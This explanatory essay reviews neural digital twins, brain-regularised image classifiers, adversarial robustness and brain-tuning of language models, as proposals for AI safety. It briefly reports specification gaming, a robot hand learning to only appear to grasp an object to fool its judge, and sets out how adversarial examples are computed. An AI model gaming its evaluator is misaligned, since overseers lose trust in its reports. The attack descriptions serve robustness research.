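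In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a neural foundation model, a large model trained on pooled brain recordings and adapted to new animals, neurons or tasks. Its core was trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons across six visual areas in eight mice. The mice watched natural films with their heads held still and could run on a treadmill.

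The team then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice. They scored the models by normalised correlation, which compares a model's accuracy with that of a perfect model. With less than 30 minutes of film from each new mouse, the median score passed 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. Squaring this score gives a rough estimate of the fraction of variance explained, so 0.65 corresponds to about 0.42.

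The model also worked on stimuli unlike its training films, including flashing dots, moving noise and drifting striped patches. For the most sharply tuned neurons, about one in nine, its estimate of a neuron's preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. From a neuron's readout weights alone, the researchers could tell which of four visual areas it belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance. This is good evidence that the model captured part of how visual cortex is organised.

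The model's main limit, which Wang and colleagues state themselves, is that it covers only parts of the mouse visual system during passive viewing. The mice had no task, and their actions did not affect what happened next. When the researchers removed the running and pupil inputs, accuracy fell by only 2.8%. Evidently, a model can score well in these conditions with almost no information about the animal's state.

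In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented this model with moving patterns and compared its internal units with neurons in the mouse retina and V1. One middle stage resembled V1 fairly well. But the early layers contained a group of units that stayed active whatever the pattern, which has no counterpart in the retina, and the readout stage reached its accuracy in ways the researchers considered biologically implausible. They call the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

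It may not matter much whether a model of V1 shares the brain's internal process, since V1 has no motives for the model to get wrong. It would matter more for a model of a region that helps people restrain themselves. Accuracy scores are unlikely to show whether a model shares that process. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several designs for models of mouse V1 and found that a model's accuracy gave some information about its internal representations but did not fully characterise them.

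### Larger models and deeper regions

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct successor, a model trained on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The model can predict a neuron's activity from the film, earlier activity, the activity of other neurons, or any combination of these. It can also estimate a mouse's running speed and pupil size from its neural activity.

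Enlarging the network beyond about 80 million parameters brought little improvement, whereas adding recordings kept helping. So the supply of data limits these models more than computing power does, even in what Willeke and colleagues call a relatively simple system. They also note that their behavioural data cover only spontaneous activity. The model can infer that a mouse is running, but no mouse had to choose between two things it wanted during the recordings.

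Nobody appears to have published a comparable twin of the prefrontal cortex, the striatum or the amygdala. The nearest work, *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole mouse brain. It trained several kinds of model on the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of 126 mice turning a wheel for water, then tested them on recordings of another 13. The best model was 90% accurate at inferring from neural activity whether a mouse had just received a reward and 69% accurate at inferring which way it chose, where guessing would give 50%.

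Predicting the activity of the neurons themselves was harder. When the researchers hid some neurons and used each model to predict their activity from the others, the best model explained 0.19 of the deviance, a measure of error suited to spike counts. This figure isn't corrected for noise, so it isn't comparable with the scores for visual cortex. It is also an average over many regions, with no separate result for those that matter most to motives.

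Depth partly explains the lag. Wang and colleagues imaged neurons less than half a millimetre below the brain's surface and recorded 8,000 to 10,000 of them in each new mouse. The striatum, amygdala and hypothalamus lie much deeper, where researchers generally rely on electrodes that record hundreds of neurons at a time.

The other difficulty is that experimenters have less control over the input to prefrontal neurons. In a visual experiment, they choose exactly what a mouse sees and can show it again. A prefrontal neuron gets its input from other brain regions, and experimenters neither control nor record most of it. Repeating a trial is also less useful in prefrontal experiments, because a drop of water is worth less to an animal that is no longer thirsty. Mineault and colleagues expect models of areas further from the eye to need a more elaborate core and a better account of the brain's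 internal states.

There are signs in the monkey visual system that models predict neurons less well further from V1. For *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), researchers built digital twins of macaque neurons and kept only those whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the recorded responses. 84% of neurons passed in V1, but only 52% in V4. Wang and colleagues found no such drop between V1 and its neighbours in mice, so predictions may not get worse at the first step away from V1.

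The narrow range of behaviour studied is another obstacle. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, most results so far come from one region during fairly similar tasks, or from a few related regions during the same task. That may be enough to model edge detection, but a model of what an animal values would need to cover food, danger, company and rest, and the trade-offs among them.

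### Stanford's coarser model of the whole brain

One alternative is to record the whole human brain in less detail. In November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in which researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). That is around 140 hours per person.

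Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will record their brain activity with a powerful form of functional MRI, which measures blood oxygenation at a resolution of about a millimetre, and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields at a resolution of about a millisecond.

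These methods reach the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, which the mouse models omit, but they do not show single neurons. Each point in a typical functional MRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and Mineault and colleagues warn that many different models can fit such data equally well. The Stanford team hypothesises that matching both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will yield a model as detailed as one built with electrodes inside the brain.

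Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*, from March 2026, announced a similar model that predicts human brain responses to complex stimuli, and its results give some idea of the starting point. On the cleanest scans, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the average response of a group, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. Averaging across a group also removes much of what makes one person kinder or more careful than another. Stanford's long recordings from each participant could help capture those differences.

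The Transmitter reported doubts about whether the project was scientifically useful or feasible. Nine days later, the outlet's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covered a published exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, the first author of the safety survey. They debated whether models that predict brain activity also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

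The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a proposal to rate brain twins by the resolution, completeness and updatability of the measurements behind them, not just by the number of neurons. The Stanford model would rate well on completeness and poorly on resolution. The missing detail could include what matters most for behavior. KD's drive, for example, depended on dopamine, which neither of Stanford's methods measures directly.

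### Checking a twin against the inheritance argument

The inheritance argument requires a copy to keep the organisation that produces human motives and judgment. Such a copy must at least be able to prefer some outcomes to others, act on its preferences, learn from what follows and treat people as people. The table shows whether a twin of visual cortex, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, has each ability.

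| Ability | Present in the twin? | What the twin has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking outcomes | No | Predicted activity, which may include traces of reward if the recordings did |
| Choosing actions | No | Running speed and pupil size, measured in a live mouse |
| Learning from experience | No | Weights that stay fixed once training ends |
| Responding to people | Only as visual patterns | Predicted responses to any footage, with or without people in it |

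Better modelling of visual cortex would add learning, but not the ability to rank outcomes or choose actions. Real visual cortex learns, as its reward timing activity shows, so a perfect copy would have to learn too. Visual cortex does not rank outcomes or choose actions without the rest of the brain, so the copy would not either.

Mineault and colleagues describe such models as static snapshots combined from several animals, so the twin is not a copy of any individual either. They hope that a good core will capture a kind of average sensory system. Such an average is useful for studying vision, and perhaps for making AI perception more robust, but the safety case for emulation began with a particular person whom others had reason to trust.

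### A prefrontal model on its own

Laboratories have started with other regions. If someone overcame the obstacles and built an excellent twin of one decent adult's ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that EVR lost, it would probably come closest of all region-level models to containing a person's values.

In the owner's brain, that cortex helped decide whether to steal the loaf from the market stall. It received signals about the loaf, the stallholder's turned back and the owner's hunger, along with memories of earlier occasions. The twin would preserve only how the cortex's neurons responded to such combinations, but those responses would carry traces of everything the owner had learned about theft.

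Without the rest of the brain, nothing would supply the hunger or the memories. The modellers could replay inputs recorded from the owner, and the twin would reproduce the region's responses to them. The modellers could also invent inputs, but they would have little way to check whether the owner's brain could have produced them.

The twin's output would be just as hard to interpret. A burst of activity counts as wanting the loaf only because of how it affects the striatum and other regions that guide action. If an engineer connected the same output to a controller that used it as a warning signal, the system would avoid the loaf. The system's values therefore depend partly on what the output connects to, and anyone who replaced the missing regions, for instance with trained networks, would decide part of what the system values.

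The model would also lack the signals that taught the cortex. The owner learned to feel uneasy about stealing through years of reward, punishment and other people's reactions. A copy of the adult region would keep what the region had learned, but it could not revise it if a trusted friend turned out to be a thief. A model with only the region's general architecture and untrained weights would lack even that learning. Unlike the two patients injured in infancy, who grew up without a working prefrontal cortex, this model would have the region but none of the childhood experience that trains it.

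The closest human comparison is KD, who lost his drive when strokes damaged a relay connected with this part of the cortex. An isolated prefrontal model would be cut off far more completely, so it would probably do nothing. That would make it harmless for now, but its developers would have learned very little about how it would behave once connected to something that could act.

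## Whether models of visual cortex make AI perception more robust

A model of visual cortex might give an AI system some of the brain's skill at seeing, though it has no motives to pass on. People usually recognise a dog through rain or a dirty window, while image classifiers can fail on pictures that differ only slightly from their training images. Mineault and colleagues regard this brittleness as a safety problem, and their first proposal for how neuroscientists could help is to study sensory systems.

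### How image classifiers fail

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for a person to notice. To find such a change, an attacker looks for

δ = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the classifier's error. In words, δ is the most damaging change that fits within a budget ε. Researchers usually set the budget in one of two ways. An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An L2 budget caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

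Attackers can often fool a model without seeing inside it, by submitting images and adjusting them based on its answers. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human.

One explanation is that training pictures contain many patterns that predict the right label, but only some still predict it after a small change to the picture. There are far more fragile patterns than robust ones, so a network that only has to be accurate on pictures like its training set will rely on many fragile ones.

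Classifiers also fail without an attacker, when an input is unlike their training data. Mineault and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that comes to a broken traffic light in a snowstorm just as a child runs into the road. Its makers can add more examples of snow, children and broken lights to the training data, but they cannot collect every combination. Both kinds of failure become more dangerous as AI systems act with less supervision, because there may be nobody to correct the mistake.

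The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. It is the most effective defence so far, but it needs much more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. By 2024, according to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people. A method borrowed from the brain that needed less computing power would therefore be valuable.

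### Matching a network to mouse visual cortex

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used neural data as a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that steers a network towards certain solutions. Several later teams adapted their method.

They first showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to mice while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in primary visual cortex. Because the mice saw most photographs only once, the team used a digital twin's predictions in place of the noisy raw responses. For each pair of photographs i and j, they then calculated how similar the two predicted patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Finally, they trained an image classifier on two tasks at once, with the loss

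L = L_task + α Σ [arctanh(S_ij^network) − arctanh(S_ij^brain)]²

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises the network for treating a pair of photographs as more or less alike than the mouse's visual cortex does. α sets the weight of the second term, and arctanh stretches out the differences between similarities close to −1 or 1. The network has to match the similarities between pictures in the mouse cortex, but it does not have to copy any particular neuron.

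The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. When they added heavy random noise to the test pictures, the regularised network got about 50% right and an ordinary one about 20%. Similarities taken directly from the noisy recordings gave no comparable improvement.

The gain against deliberate attacks was smaller. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the typical L∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. But a control network trained on scrambled similarities reached 0.0030, so more than half of the improvement required no real information about the mouse. Adversarial training reached 0.029, more than eight times the brain-regularised network's score.

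Later work also raised doubts about whether the mouse data was necessary. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the similarities from the mouse model correlated at 0.83 with the similarity of the pictures' raw pixels, a much simpler measure. They replaced the mouse data with a rule based on pixel similarity. The network had to treat two pictures as nearly identical if their similarity exceeded a threshold, as nearly opposite if it fell below the negative of that threshold, and as unrelated otherwise. Their networks withstood random noise and two types of attack about as well as the ones trained on mouse data. Neither method helped against a third type of attack.

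The similar results suggest that the classifier learned something quite simple from the mouse recordings, such as to ignore small differences between nearly identical pictures. This is useful, but engineers can train a classifier to do it without brain recordings.

### Experiments with monkey neurons

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of several image classifiers with the VOneBlock, a fixed model of primary visual cortex. The VOneBlock filters each image for edges of particular angles and sizes, using settings drawn from measurements of macaque neurons. It then adds random noise that grows with the strength of each response, as noise does in real neurons. Mineault and colleagues list accuracy gains under attack of about 37 percentage points for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and 18 points for AlexNet, an older network. Both networks classified images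 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

These gains depended on weak attacks. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, found that Dapello's team had used attacks at one sixteenth of the standard strength. Su and Kempe put the same front end on a small network, trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at the standard strength. It got 9.5% right, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 31.5% for an adversarially trained network. On a second set of attacks the two networks scored about the same, at 28% and 26%, but an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

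Su and Kempe then replaced the monkey-based filters with a wavelet scattering transform, a standard mathematical filter, followed by random noise. That network reached about 25% accuracy against the attack that had reduced the VOneBlock to chance, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 59% to 46%. With less noise, it scored 56% on unaltered pictures and about 21% under attack. Their test used a smaller network and easier pictures than the original, so it is not an exact replication. Still, it shows that copying the details of monkey cortex was not the best way to get this kind of protection.

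Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, tested distorted pictures instead of deliberate attacks. They recorded 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques, which between them viewed about 24,000 photographs. They then trained a 19-layer classifier, VGG-19, both to label pictures and to predict the neurons' responses, with the two tasks sharing the same early layers. Its training included no distorted pictures, but it did better than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 distortions, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital damage. It did no better on simulated weather such as snow and fog. A control trained on shuffled responses did not improve, so the real neural data seem to have mattered in this experiment.

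Dapello and colleagues later turned to inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. They trained CORnet-S, a network whose layout loosely follows that pathway, to match how 188 macaque neurons represented 2,880 images. According to Mineault and colleagues, the network's accuracy under attack rose by 21 points on images like those the monkeys saw and by 11 points on a different set of photographs. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, adds that the network's mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of object became more like human mistakes. However, the 21-point gain was measured under an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.001, which limits the change to each pixel to about a quarter of one brightness step.

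### Human recordings and later visual areas

*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extended the approach to people. The researchers trained separate copies of ResNet-18 to match successive areas of the visual pathway, using functional MRI scans of volunteers who viewed thousands of natural scenes. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to earlier ones. Copies trained on random signals, or on responses to the wrong pictures, were less robust than the properly matched ones.

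This result complicates the case against using neural data. Attias and colleagues tested their pixel rule only as a substitute for recordings from primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges. Neurons in later areas respond to more complex features, so pixel similarity may be a much poorer substitute for recordings from those areas.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the later areas help. A popular theory was that brain data teach a network to rely on a picture's coarse layout rather than its fine detail. Another was that the network learns to rely on a narrow band of medium detail that people use to recognise objects. Both initially looked right, because robustness across the networks correlated strongly with reliance on the medium band (rank correlation 0.98)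 and on coarse layout (0.87).

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks, without any brain data, to rely more on one or both of these bands. Increasing reliance on medium detail did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Increasing reliance on coarse layout helped only a little, even though it changed which bands the networks relied on far more than the brain data had. The benefit of brain data therefore appears to come from something else, which nobody has yet identified. Until it is identified, engineers have little basis for predicting which new attacks or conditions the benefit will cover.

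### Why undefended networks are the wrong comparison

Most of these teams measured their gains against networks with no defence. An undefended network gets almost nothing right under a strong attack, so even a modest improvement looks large. For a developer who needs a safe system, the useful comparison is with the best available defence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of one leading adversarially trained network, Swin-L, which labels 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and still gets 62% right under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 4/255.

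Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to see how much brain data could add to such a defence. They used an artificial network in place of a real brain, because nobody can collect unlimited recordings from a real one. They made this "teacher" robust by adversarial training on MNIST-1D, a small synthetic dataset. They then trained "student" networks on limited data and attacked them.

With the smallest dataset and a fixed attack strength, a student that learned only the correct labels scored 45%. A student that also matched the teacher's internal similarities, as in Li and colleagues' method, scored 62%. This second student was shown the teacher's responses only to unaltered inputs, so it gained some robustness without being trained on attacks. A student that went through adversarial training itself scored 68%. Combining the two methods added at most 1 percentage point to adversarial training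 alone. A gain of one point is still useful, because getting it from adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computing.

The simulation also favored the brain-based method, because the researchers could read every unit in the teacher without error and generate as much data as they liked. When they repeated it on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's signals, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, so Li and colleagues needed a digital twin to clean them. A good twin might preserve some of the benefit, but the simulation gives little reason to expect it to replace adversarial training.

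Mineault and colleagues suggest recording how neurons respond to adversarial images as well as ordinary ones, so that researchers can train the digital twin on both sets of responses.

### How robust brains are

The researchers knew that the teacher in the simulation was robust, but they have to test whether a real brain is. These tests have found less robustness than most people assumed.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested adversarial attacks directly on neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. They recorded from 21 sites and fitted a network to predict each site's response. They used the network to design small image changes that should disturb the site, showed the monkey the altered images, and refitted the network to the results. After six days of this, they compared the sites with single units in artificial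 networks. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive to such changes than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Better attacks could only have increased the sites' measured sensitivity.

The changes were tiny. Each image has about 150,000 pixel values, so an L2 budget of 2.5, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than two brightness steps. On average, a slightly larger budget was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to its most preferred pictures. Volunteers who looked for changes at a budget of 1 did barely better than chance.

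Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how monkeys can see so well with such sensitive neurons. Other neurons, in the same area or in later ones, may correct the errors, or primate vision may be less robust than it seems. Testing the second explanation requires experiments on whole observers, because a disturbed neuron does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran such a test on people. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Changes designed with an ordinary network barely affected their answers. Changes designed with an adversarially trained network, at an L2 budget of 30, made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of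 the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

A budget of 30 is visible because it shifts each pixel value by about 20 steps on average. Guo and colleagues had warned that anyone with a budget above 20 could fool people by pasting a new object into the picture. Gaziv and colleagues partly answer this worry with a control. They blended in a real picture of the target category at the same budget, and it did not sway the volunteers. People are evidently especially sensitive to the changes found using the network.

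Other studies disagree about how far attacks on networks affect people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that they have some effect. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after controlling for superficial cues such as colour and for the answer options. The choice of network and images probably explains part of the disagreement, since Gaziv's experiment found a large difference between ordinary and robust networks.

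People are clearly much harder to fool than undefended networks, but their measured lead over adversarially trained networks is modest. In Gaziv's experiment, fooling a person typically took about twice as much change to the picture as fooling a robust network. Even that may overstate the lead, because researchers can calculate a nearly ideal attack on a network but can only guess at one for a person. Learning from the brain may therefore not make networks much more robust to small, deliberate changes. It looks more promising for unfamiliar conditions, where Safarani and colleagues judged their own networks to be far behind human vision.

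### Robust networks that still see differently from people

Even a network that resists attacks may not categorize things as people do. Some earlier studies found that adversarially trained networks resemble primate visual cortex more than ordinary ones do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine such networks with recordings from two later areas of macaque visual cortex and found that adversarial training had made them less similar to ordinary networks but no more similar to the monkeys' brain responses.

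To study behaviour, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time, whereas the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time.

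The score of one half is partly an effect of the design. Every answer had to agree with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the four scores were bound to average about 50%. A better guide is how 17 other robust networks, which had no role in making the pictures, performed. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The pictures are deliberately strange, and the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But safety engineers most need to know what a system will do with strange pictures, and a high score against attacks is poor evidence that the system will see what a person would see.

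### Perception and aims

If all these difficulties were overcome and a model of visual cortex gave AI systems vision as reliable as a careful person's, it would prevent some accidents caused by perception errors. A car would no longer mistake a child in the snow for a snowdrift, and a vandal could not make it misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on the sign.

Better perception would make an AI system more competent at pursuing its goal without changing the goal itself. Consider a robot at a market stall whose only goal is to collect as much bread as possible. Poor vision might lead it to grab a hat by mistake, while perfect vision would let it find the loaf every time and see when the stallholder's back was turned, making the bread easier to steal. Better perception therefore adds to safety when the goal is acceptable, but can add to the danger when it is not.

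Robust perception might help with goals indirectly, when developers use one model to judge the behaviour of another. A system in training can learn to get good ratings from its judge without doing the task well. For example, a robot hand can learn to position itself so that it only appears to hold an object from the camera's angle. A judge with fewer visual blind spots would be harder to fool, but the developers would still have to decide what it should reward.

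## Whether brain recordings can teach AI human concepts and moral judgment

An AI system can see a scene accurately and still sort what it sees into different categories from the person giving it orders. For example, a household robot asked to clear the rubbish off the kitchen table will throw out unopened letters if it groups them with wrapping paper. Mineault and colleagues think this kind of misunderstanding is most dangerous in unfamiliar situations. One proposal they assess is to train AI on recordings of human brains so that it learns human concepts.

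Recordings might also show how someone reached a judgment. Suppose two people agree that a woman who took a loaf of bread from a market stall without paying did nothing wrong. One thinks so because she believed she had paid, and the other because bread is cheap. An AI trained only on their verdicts cannot tell these reasons apart, so it has to guess what each person would say about a woman who knowingly took a loaf without paying. If the two reasons produce different brain activity, recordings could help the AI guess correctly. Training a model on the steps as well as the answer is called process supervision. Asking the two people for their reasons would be simpler, but people cannot always explain their own judgments.

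Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems internally represent the same things as similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) surveys research on it. Two systems can be aligned in this sense and still differ in their goals and conduct.

### Human judgments of similarity

The best results so far come from people's answers rather than recordings of their brains. Mineault and colleagues point out that 90 of ImageNet's thousand categories are breeds of dog. A network trained on those labels learns a lot about terriers, but the labels provide little training signal for learning that dogs and fish are both animals.

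Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, corrected this with a simple psychological task. A person looks at pictures of three objects and picks the odd one out, which shows which two they consider most alike. The team took answers about 1,854 objects from an existing dataset and used them to adjust a large vision model. If x is the list of numbers with which the model represents a picture, the adjusted version is

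x′ = Wx + b

where W and b are the same for every picture. The similarity S of two pictures is the product of their adjusted lists, and the probability that the model pairs i with j and rejects k is

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose S is 2 for a lizard and a leaf, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the leaf. The model then pairs the lizard with the leaf 67% of the time and with the dog 24% of the time. Ordinary vision models make this kind of mistake because lizards and plants often share colours and backgrounds. Training changes W and b until the probabilities match how often people choose each pair.

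The adjusted model matched people's judgments on 61.7% of new triplets. The highest possible score was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the model to judge a much larger set of ImageNet pictures, and trained other vision models to reproduce those judgments.

The test of these models used new answers from 473 people. On broad distinctions, such as animals against tools, ordinary models agreed with the majority on 36% to 57% of triplets, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models scored 66% to 69%. A single person agreed with the majority 62% of the time, so the retrained models matched the typical answer more often than most individuals do. They were also less certain about the triplets that people took longer to answer. In 32 of 40 comparisons, retraining made the models better at recognising a category from one labelled example.

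This is strong evidence that developers can transfer human concepts to a machine without a brain scanner. But transferring concepts is far from transferring values, since learning to group lizards with dogs doesn't teach a model whether to be kind to them. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so matching them perfectly might not be desirable.

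### Speech models tuned on brain scans

Brain-tuning means training an AI model further so that its internal activity predicts recordings of people's brains. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used functional MRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories. They tuned three speech models separately for each listener to predict activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the auditory and language regions.

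They then tested the models on a story left out of the training. Two of the three matched the language regions about 30% better than before, and the third did not improve. Tuning on scans that did not correspond to the audio made the match worse, so the improvement depended on the brain's responses to that audio. The tuned models also did better at most practical tasks, including recognising speech. The exception was recognising a speaker's emotion, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. This was arguably the closest to a social task of those they tried, although the researchers think it depends mostly on tone of voice.

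A follow-up study makes it less clear that the scans were necessary. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned one model on three people together, using up to 16 hours of stories, and improved its match with the brain by as much as 50%. On the two practical tasks they tested, performance rose with the amount of data until it equalled that of a speech model tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model. Researchers can generate that activity for any sentence without scanning anyone.

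Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, took the reverse approach, training three small language models to keep predicting words while ensuring that their internal activity predicted activity in the brain's language regions poorly. Across more than 200 language tests, these models did worse overall than controls trained the same way but with the scans in the wrong order. Models tuned towards the brain beat the controls in every setting, but did not always beat the original model. The lower scores of the first group are not very surprising, because language regions respond to grammar and meaning, so a model that loses whatever predicts their activity will probably lose some of both.

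These experiments concern language, but people also use other brain regions to think about one another. According to *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), the language system passes information about people's beliefs to a separate network, centred on an area above and behind the right ear. Moussa and colleagues chose brain regions for their role in hearing and language, and none of their tests covered what a character in a story believed or ought to do.

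### The moral reasoning experiment

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing values directly. The researchers used existing scans of people who read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral acts, some of them accidental, and rated each act from 1 to 4. They tuned versions of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on these scans, on written moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. The models had between 108 million and 864 million parameters, which was small even for 2024.

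Each model's match with the brain was scored as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 would be perfect. Tuning on both the questions and the scans changed the score from 0.217 to 0.213 for the larger BERT model, from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa, and from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa. None of the tuning methods produced a significant gain.

The scans did not reliably help with the moral questions either. RoBERTa averaged 81% with the scans and 79% without them, while DeBERTa averaged 53% with them and 64% without. Results varied widely between training runs.

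Mineault and colleagues suggest that scarce data could explain this result, and Karpov's team also call for more data. Functional MRI is noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend scanning a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. The speech experiments support this recommendation, since the match kept improving as Moussa and Toneva added hours of stories.

The scores also probably did not measure anything specific to moral reasoning. As a control, Karpov and colleagues scored the models on visual regions, where they expected no improvement, and the models matched the other regions no better than the visual ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way on whether tuning added moral content.

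A better test would collect many more hours of scans and train three copies of the same model, the first on the volunteers' scans, the second on the same scans in shuffled order, and the third only on the volunteers' ratings. If the first copy predicted the volunteers' judgments of new cases no better than the third, that would be serious evidence against the idea that brain recordings can teach AI human judgment. Nobody appears to have run this test.

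A later study, *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model may not need brain scans to match the brain's social regions more closely. The researchers made six versions of each of three larger language models, each specialised in a subject such as numbers, space or social life. They either trained the model on relevant text or added an instruction to concentrate on the subject. For each subject, they then ranked the six versions by how well they predicted activity in the associated brain regions.

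In Sourati and colleagues' main example, which used only instructions, the version that matched a region's subject had an average rank of about 1.9, where chance would give 3.5. The effect was in the same direction in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and was significant in 12. The overall match with the brain hardly changed. They conclude that models trained on text may already represent these subjects, and that specialising the models makes those representations more prominent. Social thinking covers more than moral judgment, but after this result, researchers making the case for brain-tuning would have to show that scans of moral reasoning teach a model something that a one-sentence instruction cannot bring out.

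### How much information a recording carries

Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second across many languages. Another estimate puts the limit for many kinds of visible behaviour at about 10 bits a second. Mineault and colleagues compared these figures with the best reported rates at which researchers have read information from human brains. The table gives a selection.

| Method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second |
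|---|---|---|
| Electrical recording | Speech | 13.3 |
| Functional MRI | Text | 7.0 |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.6 |
| Electroencephalography (EEG, electrodes on the scalp) | Spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS, light shone through the skull) | One of three categories | 0.08 |

At these rates, functional MRI would take five to six minutes to collect as much information as one minute of talking conveys, and fNIRS would take more than eight hours. EEG has reached 16.9 bits a second when people look at flickering symbols, but that information mostly identifies which symbol they are looking at.

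Functional MRI is also expensive because it needs a dedicated room, a technician and coolant for the magnet, whereas developers can collect people's choices cheaply over the internet.

The figures measure how fast researchers recovered particular kinds of message. They are not a strict limit on what a model could learn, because a recording may contain other useful information that nobody was trying to decode. Still, brain data is worth its cost only if it becomes much cheaper or reveals something that people's behaviour does not.

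Brain recordings could most plausibly teach AI the judgments that people hide or cannot put into words. For example, a person rating a chatbot may give a flattering answer high marks while privately doubting it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes an EEG signal that appears automatically when someone notices an error. A similar signal might reveal the rater's doubt.

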